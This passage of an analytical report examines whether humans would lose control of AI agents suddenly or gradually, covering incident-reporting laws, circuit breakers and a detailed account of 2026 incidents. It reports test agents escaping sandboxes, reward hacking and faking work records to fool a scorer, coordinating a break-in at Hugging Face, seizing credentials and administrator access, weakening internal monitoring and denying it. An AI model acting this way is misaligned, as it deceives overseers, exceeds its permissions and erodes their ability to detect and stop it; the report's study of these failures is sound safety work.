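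His most useful suggestion is to make a shutdown less harmful by preparing reserves of food, medicine and backup power in advance. Leaders who know that people would survive an emergency shutdown are more likely to authorise one when it is necessary, and they could decide faster.

### What the rules require

Governments can respond only to incidents they hear about. Several laws and agreements now cover incident reporting, but few provide any power to stop a model.

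| Instrument | Binding? | Reporting deadline | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own |
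| California's SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No specific power, but fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No specific power, but fines |
| White House accord | No | None | None |
| Paris declaration | No | "Early warning", with no timetable | Companies promise to shut down their own systems |

The deadlines usually run from when the developer learns of the incident. Under the Code of Practice, they run from when the developer knows that its model was involved, so the time taken to detect the incident and trace it to the model isn't counted. The government then has to decide what to do. Before the Commission asks for a withdrawal, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer under the AI Act, which is reasonable for a dispute about compliance but too slow for an emergency measured in hours.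 A withdrawal would take the model off the European market, but the developer might still be able to run it in its own data centres.

Near misses can fall outside these rules. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but that future incidents may not qualify. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as death or serious damage to property. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, as well as some cases in which a model deceives them outside a test. Regulators might not hear about an agent that left its permitted computers but harmed nobody, even though the incident could be an excellent warning.

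The White House accord of September 2026 relies on the companies to find and fix problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page accord in which six companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, outside evaluators and a board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord on identifying and resolving problems "promptly", but none of the four commitments sets a deadline or lets an outsider order a shutdown. A federal task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

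The signatories of the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 agreed to set up early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, five other countries and ten companies signed, but the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not. Other reports count seven companies or list Japan among the signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

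Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the declaration but that such promises never work without regulators to enforce them. He is probably right about companies that would lose money by complying. A public promise could still help a chief executive who wanted to shut a system down and had to justify the decision to investors. The promise would not help with a system whose developer had not signed.

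Governments may also have more power than AI laws suggest. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* describes how US authorities forced developers to withdraw frontier models on national security grounds in mid-2026. Головне в Україні's *Розвідки Five Eyes*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic had to switch off a version of its Mythos model after the government ordered it to suspend foreigners' access. The US can evidently get a product withdrawn without waiting for Congress. But Anthropic complied and only had to switch off its own product, whereas anyone trying to shut down escaped agents would first have to find them.

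### Why markets and reactors stop faster

Stock exchanges and nuclear power stations can stop a dangerous process in seconds. During the 2010 Flash Crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. This stopped the fall before the exchange knew who or what had caused it, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash, and US prosecutors took five years to charge a British trader with contributing to it.

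A separate rule for halting the whole stock market did not take effect that day, because it required a 10% fall and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%. Regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks five weeks later and eventually lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. Trading in all US stocks now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

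Nuclear reactors also shut down before anyone has diagnosed the problem. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If sensors detect a dangerous pressure or temperature, the protection system cuts the current and the rods drop in within a few seconds, ending the chain reaction. A power failure has the same effect. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to work this way, disconnecting systems by default if something disables the breaker.

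Both systems are quick because people agreed on the trigger beforehand, gave somebody or something the authority to act on it, and accepted that some responses would be unnecessary.

| | Stock market | Reactor | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed trigger | A set fall in prices | Set limits on pressure, temperature and other readings | Companies set their own, with no common measure |
| Prior authority | Exchange rules | The protection system acts without asking anyone | Developers can stop their own runs, but nobody can stop all companies' systems at once |
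| Cost of a false alarm | Minutes of lost trading | About $1 million a day in lost electricity for a large reactor | Small for a test run, possibly enormous for a hospital or power grid |

AI developers can already put automatic circuit breakers on their own test runs. They can limit how many actions an agent takes in an hour, or cut its network access when it tries to reach an unapproved machine. The gaps are mostly between organisations. A cloud provider, a bank and a regulator have no shared measurement they could use to act at the same moment.

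False alarms are a serious problem because real incidents are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of real incidents and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while a real incident happens on one day in 10,000. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Pausing the AI agents is still worthwhile on average if the chance that an alarm is real is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of a pause and *L* is the loss it would prevent. If a pause costs $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, the threshold is 1%. Since 9% is above that, the company should pause the agents at every alarm.

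Now suppose hospitals come to rely on the agents, so a pause costs $200 million. The threshold rises to 20%, and a company that trusted the same monitor would do more harm than good on average. Growing dependence can thus make an automatic breaker too expensive to use, even though it works as well as before.

Automatic breakers can shut a system down without preventing further harm. In March 2011 the running reactors at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami knocked out the cooling about 50 minutes later, and three cores melted. Similarly, if an AI system had already altered hospital records or sent false orders, switching it off would not undo the damage.

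China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the week. Investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices towards the limit that triggered it faster. An adversarial AI system could also react to a published threshold, by staying just below it, so circuit breakers are much more promising for accidents than for a treacherous turn.

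### Christiano on confusion and dependence

Paul Christiano argued in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026 that a capable AI system could make people unsure what they were responding to. Gibbs reports that Christiano thinks such a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action to shut AI down, an ordinary person would not be able to tell whether AI had caused the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI.

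This would slow people in identifying who was responsible and deciding what to do more than in noticing the problem. Everybody might know that something was badly wrong and still disagree about whom to stop. A minister who ordered a shutdown would need engineers, police and network operators to obey, and some of them might believe that the minister was staging a coup. Their suspicion would be reasonable, because people could use obedient AI systems to seize power.

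Christiano's other concern is dependence on AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so they will need AI to measure and review other AI. He also sees risks in going without AI while other companies and countries use it. Switching everything off could remove the tools for finding out what had happened, and might leave a country exposed to a rival that kept its systems running.

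The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately. Even a successful pause could be risky, because he thinks very powerful systems, or the methods for building them, might leak or be stolen while their developer delayed release. He therefore recommends slowing down now, until developers and governments have what they need to slow down later. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises those needs as security, governance and risk management.

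People have acted quickly while confused in at least one past crisis. On the morning of 11 September 2001, US air traffic managers ordered every civilian aircraft to land, although they did not know who was attacking or how many planes were involved. More than 4,000 aircraft were in the air, and the skies were almost empty about two and a half hours later. The managers did not need to know who was behind the attack, because landing everyone was safe in any case. They also had pilots who obeyed, airports with room for the planes, and a country that could manage without flights for a few days. Christiano's point about dependence therefore seems stronger than his point about confusion. People can act without understanding a crisis if they can tolerate the consequences of the drastic option, and dependence on AI would make those consequences harder to tolerate.

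### Whether alarm would speed up the response

Fear can make institutions act much faster. New trading pauses for individual stocks came only five weeks after the Flash Crash because the crash had frightened regulators and investors. The AI incidents of summer 2026 led to a similar burst of activity. On 21 September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new UN institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The White House accord followed eight days later and the Paris declaration in November.

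Most of this activity produced statements. The leaders' call is not binding and does not specify which technical thresholds would trigger intervention, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its original signatories. Stock market regulators moved faster partly because they already had authority over the exchanges and a numerical threshold to put in the rule. Alarm about AI could speed up the next response considerably if governments used it to obtain similar authority and settle on thresholds. If the alarm faded before they did so, they would respond almost as slowly as before.

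Alarm during an incident makes leaders more willing to accept a costly shutdown, which shortens the decision stage, but also more likely to blame AI for an ordinary outage. A few expensive, mistaken shutdowns could leave the public less willing to support the next one, when the danger might be real.

### A timeline for a hypothetical incident

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, an AI agent at a payroll company starts a copy of itself on a server it has no permission to use. The number of unauthorised copies then doubles every two days until people remove them. The times in this example are invented.

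| Stage | Prepared | Competent but improvising | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes to 1 hour | 6 to 24 hours | 5 to 20 days |
| Attribution | 1 to 4 hours | 1 to 3 days | 3 to 10 days |
| Decision | 0 to 1 hour | 12 hours to 2 days | 3 to 14 days |
| Execution | 10 minutes to 2 hours | 6 hours to 2 days | 2 to 7 days |
| Total | 1 hour 20 minutes to 8 hours | 2 to 8 days | 13 to 51 days |
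| Copies by then | 1 | 2 to 16 | About 90 to millions |

In the middle column, a cloud provider notices strange activity between Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning. Its engineers take one to three days to trace it to the payroll company, because each company has only half the records. The payroll company's executives then hesitate for up to two days, since thousands of employers use the product to pay wages. Removing the copies and changing the passwords takes up to two more days.

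The prepared companies have the same engineers, but they share records in a common format, keep a list of where their agents run, and let whoever is on duty suspend the product. In the slow case, nobody finds the copies until a customer asks about an unexplained bill. Unlimited doubling would produce about 47 million copies by the end of the longest delay, so the copies would run out of suitable machines before then.

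Reporting deadlines matter less than these delays, but a long deadline can still do harm. If the payroll company's AI supplier discovered a single copy and took 15 days to tell the authorities, and nobody removed any copies in the meantime, there would be about 180 by the time it reported. If it reported after 72 hours, there would be about three.

Adding up the shortest times for each stage, and separately the longest, probably exaggerates the range of total response times, because a company that is slow at one stage may be quick at another. This doesn't hold if one cause delays every stage. For example, an adversarial system that disrupted the responders' communications could slow detection, attribution, decision and execution together.

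Whether this counts as a sudden loss of control depends on the middle column, which shows how long competent people need to respond with the arrangements they have. If recoverability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 in a day, even the quickest improvised response would be too late, so the loss would be sudden. The prepared companies' arrangements would leave time to act. If the fall took ten days, the loss would be gradual by this definition, but the slow company would still lose control because nobody had been checking.

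The improvising companies could save most of their time by suspending the agents as soon as they noticed something odd and looking for the cause afterwards, as happens at exchanges and reactors. Without having to find the cause and decide on a response first, they would need between 12 hours and three days and would face at most three copies. If the alarm was false, some employers would pay their staff late.

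## Testing the claim on the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI faced a real version of the payroll company's problem. Agents in its cybersecurity tests got onto the internet on 8 July, and staff began shutting the tests down on 19 July, almost 12 days later. In the meantime, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acted more slowly than the improvising company in the example and slightly faster than the slow one.

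Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were involved. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

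### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in separate environments without direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

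The trouble started in training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the shared service, asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's internal teams had noticed. On 26 June agents made themselves administrators of the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

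Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Staff rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again about three hours after the first new runs in METR's data began.

The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. Two days later, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and shared them. Early on 11 July, agents extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. Within another 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers. They also downloaded four private collections of its code.

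Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI tools that sort through security data and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets. According to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests.

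OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and realised the agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

### An attack for the sake of a test score

The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

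*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. They did not use it, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. They then spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer.

METR concludes the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

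As METR understands it, OpenAI never ran the check the agents were worried about. The agents could have received full marks on the first night. Agents that misjudged their own test so badly would probably also misjudge their chances of a takeover, and might attempt one too early.

Some of their behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budget volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but help the other agents. One researcher suggested that they had learned this from training in which they were meant to cooperate. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

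At least 20% of the agents METR studied also considered tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small trials, and in the cases it saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people. This is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident read the same records.

### How far the agents coordinated

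OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

One agent with an unusually large budget became a coordinator. It handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or indirectly. The agents agreed on words for claiming, pausing or vetoing a job, though they sometimes duplicated work or argued.

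On the morning of 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. After one agent demonstrated a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share rose above 90% within hours. This is the closest any incident has come to AI systems turning against humans together. The agents responded to the same news, as Carlsmith suggested separate systems might, though they had not been waiting for a chance to attack. The attack probably spread more easily because about 95% of them ran on the same model, an internal OpenAI research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious.

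Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. The attack therefore lost its main coordinators more than a week before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's defenders might have had a harder time on 13 July if those runs had continued.

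### What the agents controlled inside OpenAI

The agents gained more control over OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to become administrators of the package service again. From there, they gained administrator control of a group of computers in OpenAI's cloud. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that was supposed to detect them.

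The different model matters because shutting down the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have prevented this. Their successors could benefit from what those agents had done without being in contact with them or even running at the same time.

The security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. For the nearly three hours in between, the agents had credentials that might have helped them disable the alarm if they had wanted to stay hidden. OpenAI does not report that they tried. At 17:34, one of the agents, which had control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure, finished the exercise that OpenAI had set it.

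### How people regained control

Over the next few hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's connections to the internet. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models and had locked away the weights. On 29 July they found one more version still running.

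So OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version of its model on its own computers. Finding copies on other people's computers would be much harder.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through the package service, 26 May | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July | 54 days |
| Security tool raises its first alert, 27 June | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July | 22 days |
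| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | Security tool raises the alert that leads to a shutdown, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts them off, 13 July | 2 to 3 days |
| Hugging Face announces the intrusion, 16 July | OpenAI connects it to its own agents, 20 July | 4 days |
| Security tool raises the alert that leads to a shutdown, 12:03 on 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 17:37 on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

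Hugging Face was quicker partly because it acted before it knew who the attacker was. OpenAI made its most damaging mistake on 27 June, when its staff knew that agents were misbehaving and which test they came from, but let the test continue.

Recoverability seems to have stayed high throughout, since people at both companies succeeded whenever they decided to cut the agents off. The incident was a serious loss of control under the EU and UN definitions, because for weeks OpenAI did not reliably constrain its agents. It was not a sudden loss in the sense of a collapse in recoverability, but events on 19 July show that agents can gain important powers in less time than a competent team takes to respond.

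OpenAI has since set itself much shorter deadlines. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI built the monitoring after studying this incident, and the next one may look different.

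Hugging Face's experience also supports Christiano's point about needing AI to deal with AI. Its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A model can't be recalled once its weights are published, but in this case the published weights also helped the staff respond faster.

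### Other incidents of 2026

Developers other than OpenAI also lost track of their agents. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. It also reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as early as April. One of the models published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 systems.

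The UK AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cybersecurity tests. METR cites this report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, so the behaviour isn't specific to OpenAI's training.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the suit alleges that its AI agents entered a foreign government's databases containing health information. This is probably the breach of Australia's public healthcare system, Medicare, that outside researchers discovered. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that came to light after the Hugging Face break-in.

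OpenAI began disclosing incidents more regularly in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch, which includes an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Global News, 2026).

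By then OpenAI had also had an escape during training. Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent got around its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question, and that OpenAI stopped the training run. Five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models. The California suit claims that the pause lasted only five days.

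ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks in October, and that one of them later denied it. The incident did much less damage than the Hugging Face break-in, but it matters more to the hypothesis of a sudden loss of control, because weaker monitoring delays the response to whatever happens next.

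### The incidents against the five conditions

The table scores six cases on the five conditions for a sudden takeover. "Unclear" means that the public accounts are too thin to judge.

| Case | Capability outran safeguards | Systems turned together without warning | People could not switch them off | Systems had the power to prevent reversal | Institutions were too slow | Did control return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
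| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Together, but after weeks of warnings | No | No | Yes at OpenAI, less so at Hugging Face | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Yes | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Australian health system | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, since outsiders discovered it | Yes |
| OpenAI's training run, September | Yes | No, one agent | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
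| OpenAI's monitoring, October | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

Capability got ahead of safeguards in most of these cases, and institutions were often slow. But no one found that they were unable to switch the systems off, and no system had the power to stop people from reversing what it had done.

The incidents were a weak test of the last two conditions, however. An agent pursuing a good score on an exercise has little reason to resist being shut down. When Hugging Face revoked the credentials, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. This doesn't show how hard the same agents would have been to stop if they had been trying to stay in control.

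The scores also depend on the developer's configuration. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products, their tendency to attack computers outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. So the "Yes" for July applies mainly to models with weak safeguards, and less to the products customers use. But developers test their newest and most capable models with safeguards this weak, before anyone outside the company has seen them.

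### A failed takeover or a clumsy mistake?

Christiano sees most of the steps of a takeover attempt in the July incident. The agents left their confinement, found allies, divided up the work, stole credentials and broke into another company. They practised falsifying records, and agents later took control of part of their developer's infrastructure. The only missing step was an attempt to keep that control.

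This is more reassuring if the missing part is difficult. Access to computers and credentials is useful for almost any goal, so agents with a longer-lasting goal could have taken the same steps and then continued. But they would also have needed to survive the shutdown, and the July agents, whose weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, showed no sign that they could.

Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, thinks agents like these could lead to a swarm that runs the company. In Planned Obsolescence, she calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one people get. The events of 19 July are the best evidence for her view. Agents with administrator control over research computers could in principle interfere with the monitoring or training of later models, and some of OpenAI's agents did weaken its monitoring in October. But a swarm would have to keep such control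 for much longer than an afternoon and share an aim that outlasted a test. The agents' loyalty to the message board is only weak evidence of such an aim.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read the same events as support for their continuity hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that AI becomes dangerous gradually, so people see a problem in weak systems before strong ones can make it catastrophic. The July agents were still clumsy when people caught them. They crashed the service they depended on, left their keys unsecured and attacked a company to get past a check that probably didn't exist. Investigators then had about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning to study.

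The systems in the 2026 incidents behaved worse as their training went on. This is a difficulty for Bostrom's story, in which systems behave better and better until they are strong enough to win. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden infrastructure increased during one of the research model's training runs, because the model sometimes received a reward for it. A developer who looked at the right records would have seen the increase.

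But nobody looked at those records in time, and the continuity hypothesis is only comforting if people act on what they see. Nearly two months after the agents' message board appeared, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response still did not appreciate its significance. Ignoring an early warning can also make the next system worse. Training continued during those months, so the model that led the attack learned partly in an environment where agents were already misbehaving without being stopped.

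Many security practitioners attribute the incidents almost entirely to neglected precautions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials, and the company resumed testing within three days of a crash that had exposed an intruder. Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US law against computer fraud, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread across the internet in 1988 and led to his conviction under the same law.

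This reading has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about AI systems' goals. It explains why OpenAI was slow, but not why hundreds of agents decided to attack another company. Carelessness also does not fully explain the escape, because the agents found several flaws in the package service that its maker did not know about, including new ones after OpenAI fixed the first. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

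OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The California suit alleges at least 80 losses of control in the company's tests. Many of these may have been minor, and no court has examined the allegations. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says every large developer faces such risks. Even if each incident was unlikely, a company that carries out millions of runs should expect unlikely incidents regularly.

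I find the continuity reading most convincing for the agents and the practitioners' reading most convincing for the company. Christiano and Cotra's claim is mainly about what more capable agents would do in the same position, and we can't settle that from the July records.

### The incidents nobody sees

All of these readings have a selection problem because they rest on cases that somebody noticed. People discovered the July agents because they were noisy. If other agents had done the same things quietly and removed their traces, they would not appear in the table, and the public record would make AI systems look clumsier than they are.

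Suppose there are 100 clumsy incidents and 20 careful ones in some year, and people discover 80% of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the careful ones. The record will contain 80 clumsy incidents and one careful one. Anyone relying on it would think that about 1% of incidents were careful, when the true share is about 17%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real discovery rates.

Companies also choose what to publish. According to the California suit, OpenAI had made only 27 of the 80 incidents public. If that is right, outsiders had seen about a third of the incidents the company knew about, and a smaller share of the total if the company had missed any.

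Someone assessing the claim can't just assume that hidden disasters fill the gap, but can ask how hard people have looked. After the break-in, OpenAI searched the reasoning in millions of past runs for similar behaviour. It found more cheating than it had known about, but little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The search was probably quite good at finding such plans, because the models wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. It would work less well on GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor. A drop in reported incidents after Astra's release could therefore mean either that fewer occurred or that more went undetected.

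Outside investigators could reduce the selection problem. In November OpenAI gave METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material. Apollo could therefore still miss an incident outside those periods.

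### How far the incidents should change a judge's mind

Bayes' theorem shows how much the incidents should matter. Suppose a judge starts with a 25% belief that people will lose control suddenly and a 75% belief that they will lose it gradually, leaving aside the possibility that they keep it. The judge thinks that incidents like those of 2026 had a 0.7 probability if the sudden hypothesis is true and 0.9 if the gradual one is. These inputs are invented. The belief in a sudden loss then becomes

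(0.7 × 0.25) / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 0.175 / 0.85 ≈ 0.21

so it falls from 25% to about 21%. The incidents barely change the judge's mind because both hypotheses made them likely. The gradual hypothesis predicts many survivable failures, but someone who expects a sudden loss can also expect weaker systems to misbehave first.

Other judges could reasonably choose different inputs:

| Probability of the incidents if the loss will be sudden | Probability if it will be gradual | Belief in a sudden loss, starting from 25% |
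|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 31% |

The top row applies to someone who believed that dangerous systems would show no sign of misbehaviour until the end, and who should now almost give up the idea. The bottom row applies to someone who, like Christiano, is struck by how far the agents got and thinks such rapid coordination is more typical of a world heading for a sudden loss of control.

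The six incidents in the earlier table are not independent. Four involve OpenAI, whose models share training methods and whose staff share habits, so the later cases add much less evidence than the first. Repeating the calculation for all six with the original inputs, as if they were independent, would reduce the belief to about 7%, which is too low.

Response times would be more useful evidence than another count of incidents. If responses grew slower each year, that would suggest a gradual loss of control. A sudden loss would become more plausible if shutdowns stayed quick while the agents took less and less time to gain administrator control. The July incident is the only one in 2026 with a public timeline detailed enough to measure both intervals.

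## Combining the conditions into an estimate

The judge in that calculation started from an invented probability of 25%. A better starting point would come from estimating the probability of each of the five conditions for a sudden takeover and multiplying them. The multiplication is valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, which people often forget.

### Carlsmith's six premises

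Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made a well-known calculation of this kind in 2021. He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He considered systems that can outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as hacking or military strategy, and can make plans that account for how power would help them. He split the argument into premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

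| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
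| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith told readers to treat these numbers as tentative. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. When he tried low and high inputs, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His chain covers takeovers at any speed. AI systems that took 30 years to disempower people would satisfy every premise, so an estimate of sudden loss needs an added condition about time. Of the five conditions, the one about slow institutions serves this purpose.

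In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, assessed the same premises. They were more confident than Carlsmith that people would build such systems and find them hard to align. But for the fifth premise, that a trillion-dollar disaster would go on to disempower everyone, their median estimate was 5%, compared with his 40%.

This disagreement came up again in November 2026. Christiano said that people might not recover from an incident like the Hugging Face break-in if much more capable models caused it. The blogger Zvi suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could escalate, and lists ways it might stop. The agents might get their reward and stop seeking more control, they might hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

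### How a long chain can understate the risk

Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His own figures come to about 77%. He objected partly because Carlsmith's argument requires six things to go wrong before there is a catastrophe, whereas Soares thinks several things have to go right for people to survive.

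For anyone who assigns moderate probabilities to each condition, the estimate depends heavily on whether the conditions listed are for catastrophe or for survival. If five things have to go wrong for a catastrophe and each has an 80% chance of going wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 33%. If five things have to go right for people to survive and each has an 80% chance of going right, the chance of catastrophe is 67%.

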